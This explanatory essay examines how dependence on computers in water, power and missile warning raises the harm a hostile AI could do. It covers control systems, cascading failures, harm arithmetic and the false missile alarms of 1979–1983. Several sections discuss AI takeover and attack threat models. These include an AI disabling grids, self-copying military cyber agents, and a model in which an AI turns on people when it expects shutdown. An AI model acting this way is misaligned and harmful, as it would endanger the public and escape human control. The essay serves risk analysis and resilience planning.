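# Dependence on computer systems in missile defence, power, water and communications, and the harm a hostile AI could do through them

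## What does it mean for a society to depend on computers?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss quickly endangers life, public order or defence: electricity, water and communications, and in some countries missile defence. Water and power networks are older than computers, and for decades people ran them with gauges, hand switches, telephones and a large staff. Computers now do most of that work more cheaply and usually better, but anyone who can interfere with the computers can also interfere with the water or the power, sometimes from another continent. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an AI system might one day do this. Whether it would cause a week of disruption or something far worse depends partly on practical details, such as what switches a pump on and whether anybody still knows how to start it by hand.

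### From a water tower to a control room

An industrial control system is the set of computers, sensors and switches that operates physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. For example, a pump might fill a town's water tower. A sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in the pumping station. The PLC compares the reading with two numbers in its memory, called set points. It might start the pump when the level falls below three metres and stop it at six. At 2.9 metres the PLC closes a switch, the motor starts, the level rises, and the sensor sends a new reading. This cycle is called a control loop. Control loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, according to a 2023 guide to securing industrial control systems from the US National Institute of Standards and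 Technology (NIST).

That loop runs without people. Operators work one level up, in a control room, where a server collects readings from every station at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) over radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite, and shows them on a screen. An operator who expects a hot afternoon can raise the upper set point to seven metres. The server sends the new number to the PLC, which then runs the pump for longer. If the link to the control room breaks, the PLC can usually carry on with the last numbers it received. Engineers call a system that links many distant sites to one centre in this way SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). It lets a few people look after many stations, so most stations are unstaffed.

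Some plants, especially chemical and nuclear ones, add a safety system with its own sensors and controller. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a danger limit. Builders traditionally kept this system separate from the plant's other systems, but some newer designs connect it to the ordinary controls.

*Two Decades of SCADA Exploitation* (Duque Antón, Fraunholz and colleagues, 2017) traces the use of computers in industry to the 1970s, when programmable logic controllers (PLCs) began to replace panels of hard-wired relays. Most industrial networks had no physical connection to the outside world, so their designers saw little need for security, and many older devices still lack encryption or password protection. In the early 2000s companies began opening these networks to the internet, because managers wanted live production figures on office computers,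 engineers wanted to adjust machines without driving to them, and standard network equipment cost less than the specialised kind. Once the office network is connected to the control network, a path can exist from the internet to a pump, even if nobody connected the pump to the internet directly. Firewalls limit the traffic that can take that path, and some operators close it altogether.

Known security flaws can remain in control equipment for a long time because the equipment is replaced slowly and is slow to update. NIST puts its working life at 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five for office computers. Before installing a security fix, an operator must test it and often has to schedule a shutdown days or weeks ahead.

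The uneven spread of computers used to give some protection. In *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), the US president's science advisers (PCAST) recall that in the 1990s an attacker had to understand a mix of new digital and old analogue equipment, and that accidents stayed local because fewer computers controlled equipment and fewer of them were connected to one another. They think that protection has gone, because every important system now has computers in it.

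### Measuring dependence

A society's dependence on a computer system is how much people lose when the system stops, given their substitutes and reserves and how long repair takes. A society can therefore use computers without depending on them much. Restoration time is the time from the loss of a service to its return.

An invented town of 50,000 people shows how these interact. Its tower holds one day's supply. If the control computers fail and nobody can run the pumps without them, a five-day repair leaves the whole town dry for four days, or 200,000 person-days without water. Now suppose crews can go round and work the pumps by hand well enough to deliver 80% of normal supply. The shortfall is a fifth of a day's water each day, the tower covers exactly five days of that, and nobody goes without. If the repair takes ten days instead, the shortfall adds up to two days' supply, the tower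 covers one, and the town loses the equivalent of 50,000 person-days. As a formula:

person-days lost = N × [(1 − s) × T − R], or zero if that is negative

N is the number of people, s is the share of the service that substitutes can provide, T is the restoration time in days, and R is the reserve in days of normal use. The formula is crude because s falls as T grows and crews tire, and because a thousand people without water for ten days are in much worse trouble than ten thousand without it for one. PCAST's proposed targets treat the number of people and the length of the outage separately, by limiting how many people may lack a given service for more than a certain number of days.

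The s in the formula often comes from manual fallback, the ability to keep a service running by hand when its computers are down or can't be trusted. NIST advises designers to plan for systems to step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual operation. Manual fallback can work under attack. Most of the utilities hit by a wave of attacks on water systems in the American Midwest in 2026 reported that switching to manual operation had kept their water safe, according to WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT*.

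A missile interceptor has no such manual mode. It has to meet another missile in flight, and the two may close on each other at, say, five kilometres a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, and in that time the gap shrinks by a kilometre. NIST notes that some control tasks need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably meet. So s is zero for steering, although people can still decide whether to fire. Repair hardly matters either, because an attack is over within minutes or at most about half an hour. The reserve consists of other interceptors, which may well run the same software. However, an interceptor that fails on a day without an attack harms nobody, whereas a town needs water every day. Electricity falls between missile defence and water. Crews can close a circuit breaker by hand, but nobody can react to an electrical fault as fast as the automatic devices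 that isolate it.

People can also depend on computers without choosing to. The security researcher Dan Geer argues in *A Rubicon* (2018) that risk comes from dependence and that both pass from one party to the next, so a shop that takes only cash still depends on the internet if its supplier does. In an earlier article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Geer suggests that people will tend to underestimate their dependence because nobody can add up dependencies that so many parties share. If failures are rare, people take each year without one as proof of safety and rely on the system a little more. The same article describes a total computer outage at a Boston hospital in 2002. The hospital coped by going back to manual methods, which it could do because some staff were old enough to have worked that way before. Manual fallback therefore depends partly on skills that can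 be lost when such staff retire.

### Stopping, misinforming, and taking the wrong orders

A computer can fail the people who rely on it by stopping, giving them false information, or carrying out commands from the wrong party. NIST lists all three among the incidents operators should expect.

A computer that stops working is the easiest failure to picture. The control room screen goes blank, or a pump no longer responds. This is disruptive, but everyone knows about it at once, and a trained crew can drive out to deal with it.

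False information is harder to deal with. If the screen shows a full water tower while the real one is draining, the operators have no reason to send anybody out, and may even make the shortage worse by switching off a pump the town needs. A broken sensor can cause this as easily as an attacker can.

In the remaining case, the equipment works properly but the wrong person controls it. The PLC cannot judge whether a command is sensible, and many older systems cannot check who sent it. Passwords offer limited protection because they are often weak and shared by many people, and Duque Antón and colleagues point out that monitoring software has difficulty detecting an intruder who has logged in with a valid one. Commands of this sort can break machinery, which a simple stoppage often does not. The restoration time may be hours or days if software has to be reloaded, but it can be months if a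 large damaged machine has to be replaced.

Attackers can also combine these failures by changing how the equipment runs and sending normal-looking readings to the control room to hide the change. Switching to manual control only helps once somebody decides to do it, and false readings delay that decision.

### How one failure becomes many

In a cascading failure, one failure causes the next. If a storm brings down a power line, for example, its load shifts to a neighbouring line, which may overheat and switch off. If that line supplies a substation that feeds a water pumping station and a mobile-phone mast, both lose mains power. The mast's batteries might last four hours. After that, the crew working on the power line cannot call for parts, so the repair takes longer and the water tower runs dry before it is finished.

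Grid engineers tend to use "cascading failure" for the successive loss of lines and generators. Infrastructure researchers use it for a failure in one kind of system that causes a failure in another. The online glossary CIPedia records both usages under *Cascading Failure*. In *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit separate physical dependencies, such as a pump's need for electricity, from cyber dependencies, such as a control room's need for data. A cascade can cross from one to the other. NIST sketches a case in which a power company loses the radio network it uses to monitor and control its grid. Without the network, a large generator goes offline, the grid falls out of balance, and the blackout that follows reaches refineries and water treatment works.

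Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the international dictionary of electrical terms, defines a common-mode failure as two or more systems failing in the same way from a single cause. One system's failure doesn't have to cause the next. For example, forty water companies in different regions might share no pipes or power lines but use the same model of programmable logic controller (PLC) to run their pumps. If the manufacturer issues an update that mishandles dates, all forty sets of pumps could stop on the first of March. Each company's spare controller would stop too, because it runs the same software.

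The spares fail because they are copies of the same design. A second pump protects against a worn bearing, since two bearings rarely wear out on the same day, but it does little against a design flaw that both pumps share. Geer argues that extra copies make matters worse against a deliberate opponent, because they multiply the places where the same weakness exists. Backups help when they do the same job by a different mechanism. Geer also makes the broader claim that manual methods almost never share a way of failing and that software almost always does. This is a judgement that isn't based on a count of failures, and it probably goes too far for control systems, since engineers have traditionally built each plant differently. PCAST, whose working group included Geer, sees the patchwork of American infrastructure as a possible source of strength if its owners design and run it well. But the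 move to standard computers and network equipment removes some of that variety, so the trend is in the direction Geer fears.

Regions that a cascade doesn't reach can lend crews and parts for repairs, whereas a common-mode failure can leave forty companies needing help from the same manufacturer at once. A shared flaw can also set off a separate cascade in each of the forty regions.

### What makes an AI hostile, and how to size the harm

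A hostile AI is one that acts against the people it affects, either because of its own objectives or because someone directs it to. Calling it hostile does not imply that it has feelings. If an AI floods a street because of a programming error, that is an accident rather than a hostile act, even though the damage is the same.

A hostile AI needs capability, access and motive to do damage, and arguments often confuse the three. Capability is what the system could do if nothing stopped it, such as working out how an unfamiliar plant operates. Access is what it can reach, such as networks, passwords, equipment, or people who will act on its advice. Motive is whatever would lead it to act against people, such as a criminal's instructions or an objective that its developers never intended. A highly capable system on a sealed test machine has almost no access, while a simple program that a water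 company installs to schedule its pumps is given access from the first day. If an AI breaks into a simulated power station during a test, that is evidence of its capability, but it doesn't show whether the AI could reach a real one or would ever try.

Dependence is a property of the society, so testing AI systems will not measure it. If an AI disables the invented town's computers for five days, the town loses either 200,000 person-days of water or none, depending on its crews.

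The harm can vary by many orders of magnitude, so a single word like "disaster" is too vague to describe it. The mildest case is local disruption, in which a town or region loses a service for hours or days and few or no people die. Catastrophe means serious harm on a global scale with at least ten million deaths, or roughly one in every 800 people alive. That threshold comes from the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). An event that killed a hundred thousand people would be among the worst of the century, but its death toll would be only a hundredth of that threshold.

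Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of civilisation or of human control over the future. A high death toll is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If half of humanity died and the survivors rebuilt over the following centuries, the catastrophe would be worse than any in history but not existential. People could also, in principle, permanently lose control of their future while most of them stayed alive and still had power and water.

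## Why would dependence make a hostile AI more dangerous?

The argument that dependence makes a hostile AI more dangerous has three premises:

1. Vital services need computers.
2. An AI can reach those computers, or already operates them.
3. As people rely more on the computers, their substitutes and reserves shrink.

If all three are true, a hostile AI needs less capability to do a given amount of harm. For example, the invented town in the previous section lost either 200,000 person-days of water or none in the same five-day attack, depending on its crews.

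The argument is about how much damage an AI would do if it attacked. It doesn't show that any AI would attack, and it doesn't require an AI that is cleverer than people. Few people dispute the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on the AI and the plant, and an AI that a company has installed to run its plant satisfies it without breaking in. The third is the weakest, because it is a prediction about how people behave, and some people keep a well or a generator long after they have stopped using it.

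### An adversary instead of a tool

In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) made an early version of the argument to military readers. They wrote that it had become hard to find a defence function, plan or asset that did not involve information technology, and they assumed that systems of every kind would grow more interconnected. Those claims roughly match the first two premises. They then asked what would happen if a goal-driven agent, meaning a program that has a goal and can sense and affect its surroundings, became an adversary instead of a tool.

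Eshelman and Derrick's precedents were mostly computer worms, such as Code Red in 2001 and Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010. These programs had no hostile intent of their own, but the simple goals people set for them were enough to cause trouble for economies and defence departments. For more capable programs, Eshelman and Derrick draw on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to use resources efficiently, keep the ones it has and acquire more. In one of their examples, an AI shuts down a power grid that it has no current use for, even though the grid is people's main supply.

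The worms are fairly weak evidence for this. People wrote and released them, and Stuxnet is the only program on Eshelman and Derrick's list that targeted machinery. Eshelman and Derrick also treat dependence as a reason to take AI adversaries seriously, but don't draw the argument's conclusion that it lowers the capability such an adversary would need.

Ten years later, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) described a more specific version of the worry, in which armed forces might build AI agents to plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. Such an agent could copy itself across many networks, which would make it much harder to contain than a rogue drone or missile. Dubber and Lazar recommend limits on the spread of these agents, research into AI defences, and government funding for analogue backups,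 meaning equipment that works without computers. The last recommendation assumes the third premise, because governments would not need to step in if people reliably kept their own backups.

### How capable is capable enough?

Much of the debate about AI risk has concerned superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let an AI dominate the world completely. Sotala thinks this threshold is too high, and proposes "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. An AI might gain that advantage through one "crucial capability", such as cyberattack, biological warfare or manipulating people, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

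How capable a hostile AI would have to be depends on the defences it faces. In Sotala's example, the skill needed to make pathogens that pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself against them. *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), the Polish translation of the chapter that the earlier post summarises, makes the argument more fully. It counts an AI as a catastrophic risk if its offensive abilities in some crucial field are enough to overcome existing defences. The same reasoning applies to infrastructure if "defences" includes stored water, spare transformers and trained crews as well as firewalls. A society that runs these down reduces the ability that any attacker needs, so less capable attackers become dangerous too. Sotala points out that in the extreme case no special ability is necessary, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal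 could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

Defences can also improve. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were. One reply in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, is that the new defences would themselves come from AI systems, and that in the scenario the best of these are allied with one another, so they could fail to produce whatever would stop them. This is a good reply for defences such as a new vaccine or a better program for finding software flaws. It is much weaker for infrastructure, because some of the most useful defences there are water tanks and hand-operated valves,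 which people already know how to make.

Disaster researchers have a standard way of separating the danger from the condition of the people it threatens. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply it to existential risk:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes them more likely to fail, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard reaches those systems. A major earthquake, for example, is a risk only if the earthquake zone contains buildings that it could bring down. With a hostile AI, the hazard is the AI's capability and motive, exposure is the set of control systems it can access, and vulnerability is mostly dependence on computer systems. Liu and colleagues criticise people who study existential risk for looking mainly at hazards. Their examples of vulnerabilities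 include centralised, uniform electricity grids and the worldwide use of SCADA, the systems that link many distant sites to one control room.

Computers can raise exposure and vulnerability together. A water company increases its exposure when it connects its pumps to a network, and increases its vulnerability if it then lets go of the crews who can run them by hand. In a formula that multiplies the two factors, doubling both quadruples the risk, even though the AI hasn't changed. The formula is only a rough guide, however, because it suits earthquakes better than an AI that can look for targets where exposure and vulnerability are both high. A country might have healthy reserves on average and still contain three or four cities with none.

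### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of reserves. Suppose a water network serves 1,000,000 people. 20% of them have a complete substitute, such as a private well. The other 80% have only the water they keep at home, which lasts two days.

harm = people served × share without a substitute × (days of outage − days of reserves) × harm per person-day

The harm is zero if the reserves outlast the outage. The formula for the town in the previous section was slightly different because everyone there drew on one shared tower and got a partial supply from hand pumping. Here, each household either has a full substitute or lives off its own store.

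A three-day outage causes 1,000,000 × 0.8 × (3 − 2), or 0.8 million, person-days without water. A ten-day outage causes 1,000,000 × 0.8 × (10 − 2), or 6.4 million. The second outage lasts a little over three times as long but does eight times the harm, because the reserves cover two days of each.

The argument's conclusion follows from turning the formula round to ask how long an attacker would have to keep the water off:

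days needed = days of reserves + (person-days of harm ÷ people without a substitute)

The attacker needs three days to cause 0.8 million person-days without water in this city. If, a generation earlier, only 20% of residents had lacked a well and those residents had kept five days of water, the attacker would have needed nine days (5 + 800,000 ÷ 200,000). An AI that could hold the controls for only three days would have done no harm to the older city, because the stored water would not have run out.

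The fall from nine days to three probably understates how much less capable an attacker needs to be. By the fourth or fifth day, the engineers may well have found the intruder and reloaded their software. To keep the water off for nine days, the attacker would have to get back in past engineers who now expected it, or break something that takes weeks to replace. Either is likely to be more than three times as hard as keeping the water off for the first three days.

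Like the town's formula, the linear form treats every day without water as equally bad. If the harm per person-day instead grew in proportion to the number of days since the reserves ran out, the ten-day outage would be 36 times as bad as the three-day one, since 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. The formula also ignores other services, although losing water and electricity together does more harm than the sum of the two losses. It leaves out substitutes that fail partway through, such as generators that run out of fuel. Other omissions make it overstate the harm, because people leave, neighbouring cities send tankers, and the army brings filters.

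The same formula is particularly unreliable for catastrophes. At an invented rate of one death per 100,000 person-days, the three-day outage would kill eight people and the ten-day outage 64. Ten million deaths would take a trillion person-days, which is everyone on Earth going without service for about four months after their reserves had run out. That figure is not credible, because people with no water at all die within days, so the death rate could not stay constant for that long. The formula is useful mainly for comparing moderate outages in similar places.

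### Do substitutes really disappear?

Geer states the third premise most boldly, writing that "aggregate risk is a monotonically increasing function of aggregate dependence", which means that every increase in dependence raises the risk. Geer also calls dependence transitive, because it passes along a chain of suppliers, and thinks that the risk passes along the chain without the benefit.

Geer describes how efficiency leads to dependence. When a government or a market picks the most efficient method, the alternatives go out of use, and the danger becomes visible only at the end. Geer compares this to the potato in Ireland, which suited the climate so well that the population doubled in sixty years. Each family that switched to potatoes made a sensible choice, but by the start of the famine, according to the history Geer quotes, most people were living on potatoes and milk alone. For the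 same reason, Geer thinks countries that built complete analogue networks before they had computers have an advantage over countries that went straight to digital ones. The older equipment is already paid for and still there, though only as long as somebody maintains it. Rebuilding it from nothing would cost more than any government could raise.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives a more detailed account. If a system needs every one of its N parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the probability that the whole system fails is

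1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If a system needs ten parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that it fails that year is 9.6%. With a hundred such parts, it is 63%. This is a worst case for a system of that size, because it assumes that the parts fail independently and that none has a substitute. Manheim argues that technological progress tends to move systems in that direction. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and a farmer whose horse died could often borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, and remote servers that calculate how much to irrigate. When the servers stop, the neighbouring farms stop too, so they can't help. Going back to the old methods is also difficult, because the equipment has been scrapped and the people who could use it have retired.

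Companies keep some backups out of self-interest, but Manheim argues that they will keep too few. A company can lose no more than it owns, and the public bears any further losses, so the company has no financial reason to insure against them. Companies may also believe that they have backups when they don't. Before the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers bought metallic paint from several suppliers as a precaution. Afterwards they discovered that all of those suppliers got their pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Research that Manheim cites on consumer goods, healthcare and manufacturing found that 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

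Manheim presents this as an addition to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn contains a black ball, humanity will eventually draw it, and will survive only if it has first become far better at governing itself and at stopping dangerous people. Manheim suggests that the white and grey balls could also destroy a civilisation. Each is harmless when drawn, but together they may make a civilisation so intricate that one large shock brings it down. Better policing would not prevent this, because it could happen without anyone intending harm.

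The two hypotheses overlap in the case of a hostile AI. Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on the world it arrives in, so the same AI might be a serious nuisance to a society with full reservoirs and a disaster for one that had emptied them. Manheim says the risk from fragility is probably not yet critical. Collapse would also require that people have no simpler system to fall back on, that failures are rare enough for people to build far beyond what they could repair, and that the failures spread from one system to the next or come from a shared source.

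### When computers make people safer

Geer's claim that risk always rises with dependence is false if taken literally, because computers prevent failures as well as cause them. A sensor can detect a burst water main before anyone notices it, and an automatic switch can isolate an electrical fault before it wrecks a transformer. If failures become rarer and people keep their reserves, dependence can rise while risk falls.

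Suppose the invented city's water network had ten three-day outages a decade when people ran it by hand. Residents kept two days of water at home, so each outage left the 800,000 who depended on the network without water for one day, which made 8 million person-days per decade. Computers then cut the outages to one per decade. Over the same period the remaining private wells closed, so all 1,000,000 residents came to depend on the network. With the same two days of water at home, they go without water for a total of 1 million person-days per decade. The harm has fallen by seven-eighths even though dependence has risen by a quarter.

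Manheim raises large computer networks as an apparent exception to the fragile world hypothesis. Individual computers break all the time, but the networks keep working because engineers designed them to cope with broken parts. The hypothesis can still hold, but only in a weaker form. Engineers can prepare for the faults they expect, and they try to do so as cheaply as possible, so the system may have no margin left for an unexpected fault.

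Defenders of Geer have a better reply, that the small failures may have turned into fewer, larger ones. After nine years without an outage, the residents of the invented city might stop storing water, and the last engineer who could run the pumps by hand might retire. The next outage would then last ten days instead of three, with nothing to reduce its effects. The city would lose 10 million person-days, compared with 8 million from the ten outages under the old system.

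Aviation offers some evidence that this can happen, at least with skills. Geer quotes a law proposed by Earl Wiener, a professor who studied cockpit automation, that digital devices "tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors". The journalist William Langewiesche similarly concluded from the loss of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 that automation reduces a pilot's work when there is little to do and increases it in an emergency, when the pilot has had less practice at flying by hand. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, expects that AI could repeat this pattern. An AI might make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still do more damage overall if it runs a large connected system that fails all at once. Manheim thinks that half-hearted spending on safety could backfire, because making failures rare but still possible gives complexity longer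 to build up.

None of these writers has counted failures across many systems to see whether the large ones outweigh the small ones that computers prevent. Aviation is another reason for caution, because flying has become far safer over the decades in which cockpits gained more computers. The third premise therefore describes a common tendency. Whether it holds for a particular city depends on things an inspector could check in an afternoon, such as how much water is in the tanks and when a crew last ran the pumps by hand.

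The objection from reliability weakens the argument about AI less than it weakens Geer's general claim, because reliability figures mostly record accidents. A network that fails by chance once in a century might still be easy for a hostile AI to bring down on purpose. In the invented city with its reserves intact, a deliberate three-day outage causes a loss of 1 million person-days after the wells have closed, compared with 0.8 million before. The residents are much safer in general but slightly easier to hurt deliberately. People who argue about whether computers make society "more fragile" often seem to be talking about different things, some about general safety and others about deliberate harm. The main benefit of computers that would still help during an attack is faster repair, provided that the repair tools don't depend on the computers the attacker has disabled.

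### Damage that builds up

The attacks described so far hit a society with its reserves at their normal level. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks an AI-driven collapse might happen differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" route, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions over a long period. These disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

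Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which AI-generated disinformation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unstable markets have weakened many countries over the years. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already shaky financial markets, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh claims that the attack triggers these crises but would not have been enough to cause them without the years of damage before it.

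The harm formula accounts for part of this. Suppose 80% of the invented city's residents lack a substitute, one outage uses up the city's two days of reserves, and a second outage, lasting three days, begins before anyone has refilled them. The second outage causes 2.4 million person-days of harm, instead of the 0.8 million it would have caused with full reserves. An attacker could cause this extra harm without any added capability, through good timing or luck.

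Bales describes a similar effect on institutions. At the peak of the Covid pandemic in Britain, medical and government capacity was so stretched that the health service could do little else. A run of AI-related emergencies might do the same. Bales also suggests that dependence could make a hostile AI more dangerous, though the concern is AI takeover rather than damage to infrastructure. If people had already handed much of their power to AI systems and institutions were struggling, an AI would need less capability to seize control and would run less risk in trying. Bales offers this as a possibility worth investigating and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

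Manheim treats frequent small failures as useful warnings because they show people what needs fixing, whereas on Kasirzadeh's account they mostly wear down resilience. Probably both happen, and which effect is stronger depends on whether people have the time and money to make repairs between disruptions. A power company that loses a substation every few years is likely to get better at replacing them, but it may run out of spares if it loses three in a month.

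The last steps of Kasirzadeh's scenario are the most speculative. It doesn't specify how long the blackouts across three continents last or what reserves people have, and these would determine whether the result was two weeks of severe hardship or permanent harm. Kasirzadeh accepts that the hypothesis needs more support and suggests using computer simulations to provide it.

### The AI needs electricity too

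Dependence might also protect people, because an AI runs on the same infrastructure. Sotala's chapter uses a simple model of when a rational AI would turn on people. Let P be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and let U stand for how well each outcome serves its goals. It attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 30. The AI attacks if it puts its chance of success above 30%. But if winning means wrecking the grid that powers its own data centres, success might be worth only 40, and the AI would attack only if it put its chance above 75%. A society's heavy dependence on its grid gives an attacker a better chance of doing harm, which raises P. If the AI also depends on the grid, U(success) falls, which counteracts the rise in P.

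Sotala lists several things that would weaken this restraint. An AI that could attack selectively might black out a city without cutting its own power. One that could build replacement infrastructure would care less about the damage. If much of the economy were already automated, an AI would need fewer human workers to keep its electricity and spare parts coming. Automating power stations and factories may therefore reduce an AI's need for people, even as it makes people more dependent on computers. Cooperation would also be worth almost nothing to an AI that expected its developers to shut it down anyway. And an AI may not be rational in the way the model assumes.

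The restraint applies only to an AI that has its own goals and must survive to pursue them. If a government or criminal group orders an AI to attack somebody else's power grid, any restraint depends on whether the people giving the orders need that grid, and they may live on another continent.

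## What happens when missile warning and missile defence computers fail?

Missile warning officers have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, while a water company whose computers fail has hours or days to send out crews. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers gave several false warnings of nuclear attack, and each time people recognised the mistake before anyone launched a weapon. In Saudi Arabia in 1991, a missile defence battery failed to fire at a real missile, and 28 soldiers died before anyone had a chance to step in.

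### From launch to interception

A burning rocket motor gives off a lot of infrared light, so a satellite usually detects a launch first. Ground radar picks up the missile itself some minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system of the time handled this data. Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the other two served the Pentagon.

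Duty officers at the four posts discussed doubtful signals in a conference call. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined, and if the threat persisted, the last step was a conference that included the president. As of October 1980, nobody had called a conference at that level. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine lower-level calls and another 78, about one every five days, about signals that might have meant a threat to North America.

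The system combines satellites and radar because the two rarely produce the same error. Reflected sunlight can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. In October 1979 a radar detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a missile launch from a submarine. No rocket motor was burning, so there was no plume for an infrared sensor to detect.

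Missile defence software has to do more than warning software, because it must predict the missile's path, choose an interceptor and guide it to the target. *Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, a panel advising the US government on missile defence computing, gives the time available to stop a long-range missile. The motor burns for several minutes, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the final fall through the atmosphere may last only 40 seconds. By the coasting stage, each missile may have released about ten warheads, along with decoys.

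A missile from a submarine near the coast arrives much sooner. If its flight takes ten minutes, the satellite report takes one, and officers spend six checking the report, the president has three minutes left. During one false alarm, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, about an apparent submarine launch off Oregon. Odom later recalled wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

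### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass missile attack. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the event in a memo to Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers, and NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the attack false in less than six minutes, and no nuclear-armed aircraft moved.

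Software that engineers were using to test NORAD's computers somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers wrongly reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how the error happened. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, describes the remedy, a separate $16 million test centre that kept simulated attacks off the live computers.

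A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next false alarms, in June 1980. NORAD checked its telephone lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in the machine that assembled these messages, and it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own screens looked normal.

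At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines and telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and a while later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. This reproduced the false attack, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

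NORAD removed missile counts from the message it used to test its communication lines, added a display of its outgoing messages and installed software to compare what went in with what came out. It could have taken these simple precautions earlier. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert, and GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* records that false events were still happening in 1985.

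People disagree about how dangerous these nights were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine's error and many more steps were needed after bomber crews entered their cockpits before an attack could be ordered. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argued that the same alarms might have ended worse during a crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980 had launched four missiles, one of which seemed at first to be on a course that could reach the United States.

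The senators are probably right about what happened, since there is no sign that anyone was about to order a launch. Sagan's point matters more when considering a hostile AI, because it could wait to act until a computer failure would be most dangerous.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A satellite system that the Soviet Union had added to its warning network that year reported one American missile launch and then four more. The two countries were on bad terms. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared that an upcoming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

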